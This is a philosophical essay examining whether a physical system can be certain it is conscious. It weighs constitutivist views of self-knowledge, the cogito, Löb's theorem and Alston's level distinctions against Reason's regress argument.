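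The belief that one is conscious is more secure, because its truth doesn't depend on classifying an experience correctly. Anyone who has a direct phenomenal belief must be having an experience, so if she also believes that she is conscious, she is right.

Chalmers can also exclude imitations, such as the implant's entry, more easily than Shoemaker can, because he assumes that functional concepts do not capture what experiences are like. He can therefore hold that Mary's zombie twin would lack her belief because the twin's slot would be empty, even though the twin would say the same words and have the same brain activity.

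This ensures that any such belief is true, but a person can be wrong about whether she has one. In one of Chalmers's examples, Nancy attends to a patch of colour as if it were one precise shade, without noticing that its left and right halves are different reds. Since no single shade supplies the belief's content, she has no direct belief, although she might well think she has.

Barz uses Katalin Balog's idea that a concept can contain an experience, as quotation marks contain a word, to raise a further difficulty. Suppose a man looks at a slightly lumpy tomato, attends to its apparent shape, and forms a concept of experiences of that kind. If his mind automatically smooths out the lumps, the concept may instead be of perfectly circular appearances. It would then contain his experience without fitting it, and he would be wrong to judge that he is having an experience of the kind it picks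 out. Barz concedes that this is extremely unlikely. Chalmers would presumably say that the concept is not direct, since its content does not match the experience. Without this restriction, the problem could be avoided only if the concept referred just to the particular experience inside it. The judgement would then be something like "I am having this one", which cannot be wrong but conveys very little about what the experience is like.

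Brie Gertler also defends limited infallibility about experience, as do Terry Horgan and Uriah Kriegel. All three attribute it to a special relation between people and their experiences. Gertler, like Chalmers, calls this relation acquaintance, while Horgan and Kriegel describe it as an inner awareness built into each experience. Barz argues that acquaintance does not explain infallibility. "I am not having this experience" depends on acquaintance as much as "I am having this experience" does, but it is false. And "I am thinking that writing requires concentration" is guaranteed to be true without any acquaintance. The infallible judgements are alike in that they could not exist if they were false.

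This seems to explain correctly why they are true. Acquaintance may still help explain why direct phenomenal beliefs are *justified*, which is how Chalmers uses it. Some philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, say that acquaintance is itself a kind of knowledge that requires no concepts or beliefs. If they are right, someone could know her pain without any risk of misclassifying it. But Reason's argument is about answers to yes/no questions, and she would not yet have given one.

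### The cogito

Descartes held that even an evil demon could not deceive him about whether he was thinking, or therefore about whether he existed. This argument is known as the *cogito*, Latin for "I think". The judgment "I am thinking" is self-verifying because making it requires thinking. "I exist" is also self-verifying because nobody can judge anything without existing.

Judgements like the cogito have little content. The cogito does not show whether the thing "I" refers to is a body or a soul, or whether it existed yesterday. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, Howell (2006) tries to reconcile the certainty of such judgements with David Hume's observation that people who look inside themselves find only impressions, never a self that has them.

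Reason presents the cogito as a deduction:

1. If M is asking "Do I exist?", then M exists.
2. M is asking "Do I exist?"
3. Therefore M exists.

Her reply, the Cartesian lemma, is that M has to establish step 2. Whether M is asking a question is itself a yes/no question, so the regress begins again.

In the latest version, Reason adds a complaint that she credits to Peter Slezak, whose *Spectator in the Cartesian Theater* (2023) argues that theories of consciousness often seem complete only because we supply the missing part ourselves without noticing. Reason thinks that defenders of the cogito do the same. From outside, we can see that a system that wonders whether it exists must exist, but it doesn't follow that the system is aware of wondering.

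Both replies succeed if the cogito is a deduction. If a man mumbles "Do I exist?" in a dreamless sleep, his wife can infer that he does, though he learns nothing himself. But Descartes told his critics that a person who thinks "I am thinking, therefore I exist" recognises her existence by a simple intuition of the mind, rather than deducing it by a syllogism. In the *Meditations*, he wrote that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he puts it forward or conceives it. The logician Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1962 that the cogito is better understood as a performance, because anyone who tries to think "I do not exist" defeats the attempt by making it.

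On this reading, M has no premise to establish. Reason partly concedes this in a footnote, where she accepts that a process which wrongly indicates that its owner exists is self-contradictory. Her usual argument requires that a process could give YES when the right answer is NO. No process could do this for "Do I exist?", because M could not be in the state YES if it did not exist. She instead refers readers to the Cartesian lemma, which she says concerns whether processes exist, not whether they are accurate. But the lemma is an objection to the deduction, so it doesn't apply to someone who never makes that deduction.

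Reason can also reply that M must know that its thought is of the self-verifying kind, but that demand concerns certainty rather than truth. The philosopher David Papineau told her that people do not need to solve the three-worlds problem, or even think of it, to know that they are self-aware. She answered that their self-awareness would collapse as soon as they understood the problem. But understanding the problem could destroy only their confidence. Someone who is working through it is thinking, so "I am thinking" remains true however worried they become.

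The cogito helps much less with consciousness, because things such as stones can exist without being conscious. In her latest version, Reason uses the proposition "I am not currently in a dreamless sleep", and a process in a sleeping brain might conceivably record a YES to that. If only a conscious act counts as a judgement, then the judgement "I am conscious" is as safe as "I exist". But the sleeper's YES is then not a judgement, and M still has to determine whether it has made a judgement or only recorded a YES.

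### A sentence that is true if it is provable

Reason remarks in passing that the three-worlds problem is the Gödel sentence for any self-aware physical system that can reason. A Gödel sentence means, roughly, "This sentence is not provable," and a consistent system cannot prove it. The cogito is more like a sentence the logician Leon Henkin asked about in 1952. That sentence means "This sentence is provable."

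Let T be a formal system, with axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T proves a sentence if the rules lead from the axioms to that sentence. Kurt Gödel showed how to express facts about proofs in arithmetic, so let Prov(p) be the arithmetical sentence that means "T proves p". Henkin's sentence, H, is one for which T proves:

H ↔ Prov(H)

If T proves H, then H is true, and if T doesn't, then H is false. Neither possibility is obviously wrong. Martin Löb settled the question in 1955 with a more general theorem:

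If T proves Prov(p) → p, then T proves p.

T proves Prov(H) → H, because that is half of the equivalence above. So, by Löb's theorem, T proves H.

The theorem requires Prov to meet three conditions, which it does when one defines it in the standard way:

- If T proves p, then T proves Prov(p).
- T proves Prov(p → q) → (Prov(p) → Prov(q)).
- T proves Prov(p) → Prov(Prov(p)).

Suppose that T proves Prov(p) → p. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → p). The proof then runs as follows:

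1. T proves L → (Prov(L) → p). By the first two conditions, it also proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(p)).
2. By the third condition, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). Together with step 1, this gives Prov(L) → Prov(p).
3. By the supposition, Prov(p) → p. So T proves Prov(L) → p.
4. L is equivalent to Prov(L) → p, so T proves L.
5. By the first condition, T proves Prov(L). With step 3, this gives p.

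H means that T proves H, and T does prove it, so H is true. H can be true even if T is unsound, meaning that T proves some false sentences. If T's axioms contradicted one another, for example, T would prove every sentence, including H, so H would still be true.

Löb's theorem also limits what T can prove about its own correctness. T proves Prov(p) → p, the claim that p is true if T proves it, only for sentences p that T already proves. If p is "0 = 1", then Prov(p) → p amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T does not prove that 0 = 1, so it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

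T can therefore prove a self-supporting sentence without a general proof of its own soundness. This comparison is useful for resisting Reason's argument, because M may likewise have one secure answer even if it can never show that all its processes are sound.

The comparison also raises a problem for constitutivists. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that reasons in T and adds the sentence c, "I am conscious", to its language. She also gives it the axiom that if the machine can prove c, possibly using this axiom, then c is true. This is a formal counterpart of the constitutivist's claim that a self-belief must be true. By Löb's theorem, the machine can now prove that it is conscious, whether or not it is, and without examining itself. The axiom might be true of some machine in which proving c did involve consciousness, but the proof would not show that this machine was of that kind.

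The parallel between T and a mind is limited in several ways. H is true because a derivation exists, even if nobody ever thinks of H, while "I am thinking" is true because someone is thinking it. Löb's conditions also describe an ideal reasoner. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in T, but people often believe things without believing that they believe them. People also become certain of things by looking and listening, not only by deriving them from axioms.

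The most important difference for Reason's argument is that T is abstract and cannot malfunction, while a computer running T can. A fault might make the computer print "0 = 1" and label it a theorem, and T's proof of H would not prevent this. Löb's theorem shows that a system can have a secure result without a general proof of soundness, but not that a physical machine has derived that result correctly.

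## Guaranteed truth, justification and certainty

A student has to say whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. She has no idea, so she tosses a coin. It comes up heads, so she believes that the number is not prime. She is right, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, and since arithmetic could not have been otherwise, her belief could not have been false. But she is hardly certain of it in any sense worth having, because she would have believed the opposite if the coin had come up tails.

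The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) uses guesses of this sort to criticise the view that a belief is certain if it could not have been mistaken. If p is a necessary truth, □(B → p) holds for everyone who believes p, however bad their reasons. A shared realiser would make a formula of the same form true of self-beliefs. So a constitutivist who shows that a self-belief cannot be false has not yet shown that anyone is certain of it.

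The constitutivist can fairly reply that her guarantee is better than the student's. Suppose a surgeon tosses a coin to decide whether to give a woman the belief that she believes it is raining. On Shoemaker's shared-core proposal, the surgeon can do this only by making sure that she also believes it is raining. If the coin comes up heads, her self-belief is true. If it comes up tails, the surgeon does nothing and she acquires no self-belief. The coin toss therefore could not have given her a false self-belief, whereas it could have led the student into error. It is a further question whether this makes her justified, let alone certain.

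### Truth, grounds, confidence and proof

"Certain" often describes only how sure someone feels, which philosophers call psychological certainty. Moon, in *Certainty*, describes Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Epistemic certainty depends instead on how well placed a person is to know. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, defines it as knowing something, or being in a position to know it, on especially strong evidence.

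Being unable to doubt something does not amount to epistemic certainty either. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, points out that small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, but we do not think this puts them in a better position to learn the truth. The same may be true of people's inability to doubt that they are conscious.

The table compares four students who all correctly believe that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, to show what else a true belief can have or lack. The last column applies the two definitions of certainty in Reason's 2017 version, "YES" and "no error", which the next part explains.

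| What the student has | How the student came to believe it | What is missing | Reason's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief that cannot be false | Tossed a coin | Justification | YES only |
| Justification | Read it in a good textbook, but allows for a misprint | Complete confidence, or probability 1 | YES only |
| Complete confidence | Read it in the same textbook and has no doubts | A way to establish that the belief cannot be false | YES only |
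| A way to establish that the belief cannot be false | Multiplied the two factors | Perhaps confidence, if the student is nervous about arithmetic | YES, and no error if the student can rule out a slip |

Alston would dispute the top row. He argues that a person whose belief logically cannot be mistaken is maximally justified in holding it, because hardly any justification could be stronger than the impossibility of error. But he applies this principle to types of proposition, and the coin-tosser is not infallible about which numbers are prime, since she might easily get the next one wrong. She would be a counterexample only if "true theorems" counted as a type. Everyone would then be infallible about that type, and every lucky guess at a theorem would be knowledge. Alston needs a way to exclude such types. If he has one, beliefs about one's own beliefs may still qualify, and the constitutivist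 could then argue that guaranteed truth brings justification with it.

A different example counts against the principle itself. *Content and Self-Knowledge* (Boghossian 1989) describes Sam, who believes that he is clairvoyant, though he has no reason to and some scientific evidence against it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York, despite news reports and apparently live television pictures from Washington. The pictures are part of a hoax, Sam's power is completely reliable in the circumstances, and his belief is true, but it still seems irrational. Making his power infallible would not make the belief rational, because the situation as he understands it would be the same.

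Sam has strong evidence against his belief, while a woman who believes that she is in pain usually has no evidence against hers. But Sam's case shows that a hidden mechanism in someone's head may guarantee that her belief is true without making it any more reasonable.

### Reason's two definitions

Reason first defines "M is certain of p" to mean that M is in the evidence state YES for p. All four students meet this definition, since each would answer yes if asked whether the number has factors. So do Fred and a system with a process that reverses every answer. A shared realiser could easily meet it too, and would also make the YES true, which the definition does not require. But a physical system can be in the state YES without any guarantee that the YES is true, so Reason's theorem cannot be about certainty in this sense.

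The second stage of Reason's argument uses the stricter definition, which appears later in the same article. It requires that M be able to decide correctly that its YES is not mistaken in any world compatible with its evidence. This "no error" definition belongs in the bottom row of the table. For Reason, deciding something means answering a yes/no question, so the definition already requires a check.

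We could drop the requirement that M decide anything and say that M is certain of p if its YES is correct in every world consistent with its evidence. Whether a shared realiser would satisfy this weaker definition depends on M's evidence. If M's only evidence is that it seems to have answered yes, it cannot rule out a world in which it is unconscious and some imitation of its present state produces the same answer. But if M's evidence includes its own consciousness, it would lack that evidence in any world where it is unconscious, so it can rule those worlds out.

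Chalmers made a similar objection to Reason: M may have different evidence when its process works from the evidence it has when the process fails. Reason replied that M would still have to determine whether this evidence demonstrates p, using a process that might itself fail. This is a good reply if M has to meet the no-error definition, but it is less convincing as a general claim about evidence. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* (1980), Alston says his dog knows a walk is coming because it sees him getting out its chain. The dog has no concept of evidence and could not ask what the chain demonstrates. Reason could say the dog has knowledge without certainty, which seems right, but then the extra requirement needs its own defence.

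Reason also defines "p is certainly true" to mean that p has zero probability of being untrue, or that it is untrue in no possible world. These two definitions are not equivalent. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it will hit any given point is zero, yet it has to hit some point. And if "possible world" covers every way things could have been, "I am conscious" is never certainly true, because anyone who is conscious could have been under an anaesthetic. Reason has good grounds for the restriction to worlds that M's evidence leaves open, because it avoids this second problem.

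### Why the guarantee does not produce probability 1

Suppose the woman fully accepts that a self-belief (B) cannot occur without the first-order state (M). For her, the probability of M given B is then 1, and the rules of probability give:

P(M) = P(M | B) × P(B) + P(M | not-B) × P(not-B) ≥ P(B)

If she is 95% sure that she has a genuine self-belief (B) and not an imitation of one, she should be at least 95% sure that she is in the first-order state (M). The guarantee means that P(M) should be at least as high as P(B), but it alone does not raise P(M) to 1 unless P(B) is already 1.

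The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of this problem, in which grounds can give a belief probability 1 only if they have probability 1 themselves. The search for grounds therefore continues until it reaches something that has probability 1 without relying on other grounds. It is hard to see what that could be, unless "probability" just means how confident someone feels.

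A constitutivist may object that the woman does not *infer* her first-order state from her self-belief, and so needs no grounds of this sort. The constitutivist could appeal to Timothy Williamson's account of evidence, which identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. If the woman knows that she is in pain, this is part of her evidence, and its probability on that evidence is trivially 1. The same is true of anything else she knows, such as that her bus leaves at eight. Williamson accepts that she may later lose such knowledge when new evidence comes in, and he does not equate probability 1 with absolute certainty. The constitutivist can therefore say that the woman's self-knowledge has probability 1, but this does not distinguish it from her other knowledge.

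### Knowledge without achievement

The student who multiplied the factors had to work out the answer. On Shoemaker's account, a rational person who believes that it is raining does no further work to find out that she believes it. Boghossian thinks this difference matters. To know an ordinary contingent fact, such as that a shop is open, someone has to observe something or draw an inference from what she has observed, which he calls a cognitive achievement. But anyone who thinks "I am here now" is right, and justified, without any evidence. Boghossian accepts that this is knowledge but calls it "cognitively insubstantial".

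Boghossian doubts that self-knowledge in general is insubstantial. People can choose how closely to attend to their thoughts, and they seem to learn more when they attend more closely. Adults are better than children at reporting their inner states. People also overlook things in their own minds and make mistakes about them, and Boghossian knows of no convincing explanation except that they were badly placed to gather the evidence. Parrott notes that constitutive theories, by contrast, seem to imply that self-knowledge is not an achievement. If a self-belief is just a first-order belief in a rational mind with the right concepts, it is unclear what there is to attend to or get better at.

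This is a serious objection to constitutivism about complicated attitudes such as jealousy or ambition, but it has much less force against the bare belief that one is conscious. People don't seem to get better with practice at judging that they are conscious, and adults have no obvious advantage over children who understand the question. Boghossian himself allows that people may be unable to be wrong about their sensations or ignorant of them. He says that if being in pain includes knowing that one is in pain, the knowledge is not an achievement, but he doubts that we should therefore refuse to call it knowledge. Someone who wants certainty may prefer this kind of knowledge, since it does not depend on evidence that a faulty process could corrupt.

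Shoemaker's account suggests a reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that for a rational person with the right concepts, being in certain mental states *constitutes* knowing that one is in them. A constitutivist could add that becoming rational and acquiring those concepts is enough of an achievement. But the shared core explains only why the self-belief is true. Calling that belief knowledge assumes that it is also justified, and the account of core and total realisers does not explain why it would be.

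Parrott mentions another reply, from Agustín Rayo. If having a first-order belief is part of what it is to have the self-belief, then the conditional "If I believe that I believe it is raining, I believe it is raining" is trivial, in the sense that its truth requires nothing of the world. Rayo argues that coming to know a trivial truth can still be a cognitive achievement. Mathematics seems to support this, since Frank Nelson Cole did not publish the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 until 1903. But the trivial truth here is the conditional, and learning it is an achievement for philosophers. The woman with the sore back wants to know whether she is in pain, which is not trivial, and she can find out without considering the conditional.

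### States that justify beliefs about themselves

A more promising reply is that the first-order state itself justifies the self-belief. Christopher Peacocke takes this view of judgements. When someone consciously judges that it is snowing, her judgement gives her a reason to believe that she believes it is snowing, and she need not notice the judgement first. An itch similarly gives her a reason to scratch, even if she has no further awareness of it. Coliva objects that a conscious thought such as "things will look up" might be a judgement or only a wish, and that the person cannot tell which from how it feels. Conor McHugh replies that judging has a distinctive feel.

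Declan Smithies argues that a rational person who believes something always has justification available for believing that she believes it. To support this, he defines belief as a disposition to judge consciously, which makes it harder to have a belief without being able to notice it. But a person can have justification available without relying on it. A man with a headache has an excellent reason to believe he has one, yet he might believe it only because his horoscope predicted it. Dorit Bar-On connects the state and the justification more closely for sincere utterances such as "I'm in pain", which she thinks can have their epistemic grounds in the pain they report.

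These philosophers need not be constitutivists, but constitutivists can use the idea. Aaron Zimmerman has defended constitutivism against Peacocke along these lines. The idea fits the shared-core proposal particularly well. If the self-belief contains the first-order state, and that state is the reason for the self-belief, the person can never have the belief without the reason. Peacocke's version is weaker, since the academic who judges that foreign degrees are equally good may still not believe it.

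Alston thinks it fairly plausible that feeling tired justifies someone in believing that she feels tired. He finds it much less plausible that feeling tired also justifies her in believing that this belief is *evident*. Calling a belief evident is partly a claim about how well supported it is compared with every other proposition, and tiredness seems to have little to do with that. He also distinguishes being justified from showing that one is justified, and a person can be justified without being able to show it.

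### What a constitutivist has to add

Suppose that a woman's consciousness is part of her belief that she is conscious and also justifies it. Then her belief could not have been false, and she could not have had this reason for it if it were. This is good reason to say that she knows she is conscious. To show that she is also epistemically certain, the constitutivist must add that nothing she could learn would weaken her justification.

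Many excellent reasons are not as secure as this. Reason cites Chalmers's example of an expert mathematician who learns that he may have taken a drug that destroys the capacity for mathematical reasoning. Even if his proof is sound, he now has less right to rely on it. Chalmers suggests that he could recover his confidence by insulating himself from such questions. Reason replies that such confidence depends on further assumptions, and so is not self-certainty.

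Descartes discussed a similar case, in which an atheist works out a simple mathematical truth. The atheist cannot doubt it while he is attending to it, but later, when thinking about something else, he may wonder whether his mind is built to get such things right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes still counted the atheist as certain at the time, though not in the lasting way that a systematic science requires.

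Certainty at a time is probably the best a constitutivist can hope for, and the case for it is stronger with consciousness than with mathematics. A bad proof can seem like a good one to someone who has taken the drug, but a drug that made the woman unconscious would also remove her reason for believing that she was conscious. While she is attending to her experience, she can reasonably dismiss a neurologist who tells her that she isn't having any. But this argument depends on what is special about experience, and a shared realiser alone is not enough to support it. On Shoemaker's account, her belief that she trusts her brother would also have a shared realiser, yet a friend who had watched her check his every statement could give her good reason to doubt that belief.

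None of this would satisfy Reason's no-error definition, which also requires her to be able to decide that her answer is right. If she had everything in the total realiser of her self-belief but had never heard of a realiser, her belief would be just as safe from error, but she could not appeal to the shared realiser to show that it was safe.

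## The regress objection: must the system be certain that the guarantee holds?

Reason grants constitutivists, for the sake of argument, that consciousness and the YES that reports it are one physical state, so that the YES could not be false. But she denies that this would make the system certain. She treats the guarantee as something that helps only if the system knows about it, like a spare key under a flowerpot, rather than something that works regardless, like immunity to measles. On her view, the system has to find out that it has the guarantee, and it can do so only through another process that might have failed.

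### Three versions of the reply

In the 2016 paper, Reason says that the regress does not arise if consciousness, E, settles the machine's answer, X, directly, "with no intervening process of any sort". She likens the direct case to what philosophers call acquaintance. This looks like an exemption made for constitutivists, who think that nothing comes between consciousness and the answer YES.

Reason withdraws it from physical systems in two footnotes. In one, she adds that E must also settle *that* it settles X directly, and must do so in a way the subject can be certain is reliable. In the other, she agrees that a YES would be correct if E and X were identical. But "to make use of this", she says, M must be certain that they are identical, and a physical system could prove that only through a further physical process.

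In the 2017 version, M has to determine whether its evidence state for consciousness is physically identical with consciousness itself. Reason argues that M must be able to answer YES, and that the process behind this answer might be faulty too. M should instead ask whether its evidence state *includes* the physical basis of consciousness. On Shoemaker's shared-core proposal, the self-belief includes the person's rationality and concepts as well as the first-order state, so the correct answer to the original question would be NO even if the guarantee were perfect. This correction doesn't weaken Reason's argument, because M would still have a yes/no question to answer.

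In the same passage, Reason concedes that constitutivism might allow self-certainty, but this is hard to reconcile with what she says next. If M must be certain that constitutivism is true, its truth alone isn't enough to allow self-certainty. She probably means only that constitutivism would remove one obstacle.

A year later, Reason set out the constitutivist's reasoning as a syllogism:

1. If a system of type M has property A, it must also have property B.
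2. M₁, a system of type M, has property A.
3. So M₁ has property B.

Here A is being in the state that records the YES, and B is being conscious. Whether M₁ has property A is a yes/no question, so the regress starts there. This version of the objection is much better because it does not dispute constitutivism and requires M₁ to know only which state it is in, not any philosophy or brain science. Knowing this can be difficult, because an unconscious imitation of the state might produce the same answers.

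The 2018 article offers a second description of constitutivism, in which one physical process produces both consciousness and the YES. Constitutivists should reject this description because it would give them no guarantee. A common cause can produce one of its effects without the other, as when a storm cuts off a house's electricity but not its telephone.

### The bridge premise

Let p be "I am conscious", and let A now be the statement that M is in a state that records YES and includes consciousness. Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

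1. Necessarily, if A is true, then p is true.
2. A is true.
3. M is certain of p through this guarantee only if M is certain that the guarantee holds, which means being certain of 1 and 2.
4. To be certain of A, M has to answer a new yes/no question.
5. By physicalism and the axiom of fallibility, being certain of that answer raises another question, and so on without end.
6. So M is never certain of A.
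7. So the guarantee does not make M certain of p.

Constitutivists accept 1 and 2, at least for the sake of the example, and they can also accept everything Reason says about checking in 4 and 5. The premise they should question is 3. It is a bridge from the existence of a guarantee to M's certainty about the guarantee. If C(x) means "M is certain that x", the difference is:

What the guarantee consists of: A and □(A → p)

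What the bridge requires: C(A) and C(□(A → p))

Without the bridge, M might be certain that it was conscious but quite unsure why. There would also be no reason for the regress, because each new check is added only to make M certain that the previous process worked.

Rejecting the bridge does not make M certain of anything, because 1 and 2 imply only that M is conscious, and M's belief still needs justification. The dispute over the bridge is about whether Reason can rule out M's certainty in advance.

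### The Tortoise's notebook

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise insists on turning every rule into a premise. He accepts two statements from Euclid: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He then challenges Achilles to make him accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles says that this must be true if the first two statements are. The Tortoise has him write that down as a third statement and accepts it, but still does not accept the conclusion, because he has not yet granted that it must be true if all *three* statements are. Achilles writes this down too. Months later he has recorded a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise says there are several million to come.

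The usual moral is that rules of inference and premises have different roles in reasoning. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule without first adding the premise that it is valid, and if the rule is valid, she has reasoned well.

Constitutivists say that M is in a state that cannot occur without consciousness. Reason's syllogism turns this into two premises that M has to establish, rather as the Tortoise makes Achilles add his rule of inference as a further premise. But M is simply in the state and does not use that fact as a premise to infer that it is conscious, though an engineer watching M might.

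In the journal version, Reason says that even if the cogito is an intuition and not a deduction, M still has to establish that it is asking whether it exists. By this standard, M could never just be aware of something, because it would always have to establish first that it was aware of it.

Still, Carroll's dialogue does not refute the objection. The Tortoise has no reason to doubt that the conclusion follows, but Reason's M has grounds for its questions, because physical systems break down. A rule of logic is valid whatever happens in M's circuits, but whether M is following the rule, and whether it is in the right state, depends on those circuits. Reason can therefore accept all the rules and still question whether M is following them correctly.

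### Knowing and knowing that one knows

Alston thinks that many sceptical arguments confuse two levels: what it takes to know something, and what it takes to know that one knows it. One of Alston's examples is a man who looks out of his window and says he knows that there is a car outside his house. The sceptic argues:

1. If an all-powerful spirit is directly producing the man's visual experience, he does not know by sight that there is a car outside.
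2. He does not know that no spirit is doing this.
3. So he does not know by sight that there is a car outside.

Alston replies that 3 does not follow. Cardboard would not nourish him, but if his lunch is nourishing food, it nourishes him whether or not he knows that it isn't cardboard. Similarly, if the car is causing the man's experience in the usual way, he can know that it is there. The sceptic could show that the man does not know that he knows, but this requires a further assumption, which Alston calls controversial.

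Alston answers in the same way a regress that he develops from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Suppose that a belief is justified only if it meets the conditions of some valid principle. The sceptic demands that the believer also be justified in thinking that there is such a principle, then justified in thinking *that*, and so on. Alston replies that there only has to *be* such a principle. The believer needs a justified view about the principle only if she goes on to claim that her belief is justified, and that claim, too, only needs to be covered by some valid principle. Alston concludes that "the regress never gets started."

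This applies to Reason's argument. Her official test of self-certainty is whether M can answer YES to "Am I *certainly* conscious?", which is a question about M's certainty as well as its consciousness. In the journal version she puts every question in this form so that answers of MAYBE can count as NO. But a small child who has never wondered whether anything is certain may correctly say that of course she is awake, and still be unable to answer "Am I certainly awake?" Reason's test cannot distinguish this child from someone who is unsure of being awake. If the child has any certainty, it is at a level that the test does not measure.

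Alston, however, is discussing knowledge and justification, while Reason is discussing absolute certainty. The food may nourish people who know nothing about it, but they cannot be *certain* that it isn't cardboard unless they can rule that out. Reason could consistently accept everything Alston says about knowledge and insist that certainty is different, but the bridge would then be part of what she means by "certain". A constitutivist could reply that nobody has shown that people have that kind of certainty.

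*Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* raises a different worry by arguing that rationalists who escape the sceptic in Alston's way become fideists, people whose beliefs rest on faith. This is a fair criticism of anyone who holds that every belief needs a justification and then exempts her own starting points. It would also apply to a constitutivist who believed that she was conscious *because* she trusted constitutivism. But the woman with the sore back has never heard of the guarantee, so she does not trust it, and her belief does not rest on it as a conclusion rests on a premise.

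One might try to derive the bridge from the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Alston thinks few philosophers accept so strong a principle, although he quotes a weaker version from Roderick Chisholm that applies only when the person considers whether she knows. Timothy Williamson has a well-known argument against such principles.

Even if the KK principle is true, it does not show that the system must be certain that the guarantee holds. The principle implies that a man who knows his sister's telephone number also knows that he knows it, but not that he knows how his memory stores it. Under the principle, the higher-level knowledge also comes with the lower, whereas in Reason's regress M has to complete the higher-level check *before* it can be certain at the lower level.

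Another route to the bridge is through the implications of physicalism. Reason points out in the latest version that, if physicalism is true, M's being conscious implies that the necessary physical process exists and works correctly. It doesn't follow that M must check the process before it can conclude that it is conscious. M might instead start from its consciousness and conclude that the process works. Similarly, a woman who finds herself at her desk can be sure where she is without first checking the lock, and can then conclude that somebody has unlocked the building.

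The certainty lemma does not allow this, because M would be relying on a process to confirm that the process itself works. That rule is sensible for a process that would give the same YES whether or not it worked, but less obviously so for a state that could not exist without consciousness. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) examines a similar circularity in attempts to justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable, and reaches mostly optimistic conclusions. But those conclusions also concern justification, and it would be a mistake to extend them to absolute certainty.

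### Is the requirement derived or assumed?

Reason denies that her proof presupposes infinitism, the view that a certain belief needs an infinite series of justifications, though she reports that this is a common complaint. She argues that the series follows from weaker assumptions about physical processes, and that M can derive for itself from those assumptions that it must rule out a failure.

David Chalmers privately put two objections to Reason, and both bear directly on this defence. Readers have only her account of these exchanges. She writes that she has asked philosophers to publish their responses and that none has been willing to.

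One of Chalmers's objections is that to be certain of p, M only has to be certain of p, not of an infinite series of further propositions. Reason replies that this would be reasonable if her proof took some notion of certainty as an axiom, but M derives the requirement for further certainty, as the certainty lemma sets out.

M can derive from logic and the axiom of fallibility only that logic does not exclude a faulty process. To conclude "I am not certain", M also needs the bridge premise that it can exclude only what logic or a completed check excludes. The constitutivist denies this premise. If M's consciousness is part of what M has to go on, then M's situation excludes something that logic leaves open. Perhaps M's consciousness isn't part of what M has to go on, but M cannot establish that by logic either. So M does derive the requirement, but only with the help of the bridge premise.

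Reason has replied in two ways to Chalmers's other objection, that M may have different evidence when its process works. In 2017 she says that M must still determine whether the evidence *demonstrates* p, and in 2018 that M must determine whether the evidence *exists*. The later reply is stranger when the evidence is consciousness itself, since M would have to establish that it was conscious before its consciousness could count as evidence. Chalmers could respond that having evidence is different from finding out that one has it. If people had evidence only after a further process confirmed that they had it, nobody would ever have any. The later reply therefore seems to rely on the bridge as well.

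Later work makes the requirement circular. According to Closer To Truth's *Reason's No-Go Theorem against Materialism/Supervenience*, Reason and K. Shah argued in 2021 that a self-certain system must also perform a function certifying that its own processes are physically real. They argue that the system would need to know the function's result before performing it. If a system has to certify its processes in this way, a circle is certainly as bad as an endless series. But the constitutivist objects that the system does not have to certify them.

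### A state with nothing in between

Reason's second defence does not depend on what M is certain of. In 2017 she allows that the fact in question and the evidence state that records it might be the same physical state. Even so, she says, the state that means YES must differ from every state that does not. A physical process must therefore determine which state M enters. That process can fail, so the argument continues as before.

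She is right that some process in the woman's brain determined whether she would wake up this morning, and that process might have gone wrong. But her argument requires a particular kind of failure, in which a type R process gives M a false YES.

A type R process is usually made by adding a component between the fact and the record that swaps "true" and "false". If the evidence state includes consciousness, the fact is part of the record, so nothing can be placed between them and an engineer can't produce a false YES of this kind. She could install a part that stopped M from being conscious, but the same part would keep M out of the state YES. She could also install one that left M conscious but without the rest of the self-belief, and then M would never answer.

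Reason's appeal to functions does not seem to avoid this difficulty. She argues that even if people simply "ascertain" that they are conscious, without calculating it, the ascertaining can be represented as a function from facts to answers, which some physical process must then perform. But in the journal version she explains that a function is an abstract pairing of one set with another, not an operation. Some pairings hold without any process to perform them. Every number is equal to itself, for example, whether or not anyone calculates it. Similarly, where the answer includes the fact, the process that produces the answer has already produced the fact, so no further process is needed to pair the two.

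In the latest version, Reason discusses a closely related case. She acknowledges that if p is necessarily true, there can be no type R process for it, since M can never record YES when p is false. She replies that M may not *assume* that no such process exists and has to infer it. She would presumably say the same about a state that includes consciousness. But this is a point about what M may take for granted, so the second defence also depends on the bridge.

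The exemption is narrow, though, because it covers a state only while the system is in it. If the woman writes "I am conscious" on a notepad and falls asleep, the sentence outlasts her consciousness. Her memory of having been certain is also a separate state, and so is anything she infers from it. In another footnote to the 2016 paper, Reason says that acquaintance is impossible in a physical system or, if possible, cannot affect what the system does. Constitutivists have no reason to accept this, because a physical state that includes consciousness can have effects, as any other physical state can. But they should accept that any of the processes connecting the state to its effects can go wrong.

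### Doubt after reflection

Papineau objects that people can be self-aware without ever thinking of the three-worlds problem. Reason calls this "obviously right" and insists only that their self-awareness would not survive understanding the problem. But if people who have never met the problem can be self-aware, then self-awareness does not require ruling out a fault. At most, people have to rule one out once the possibility has occurred to them. The 2016 paper similarly concedes that the proof that M is uncertain would not apply if M could not reason well enough to follow the argument.

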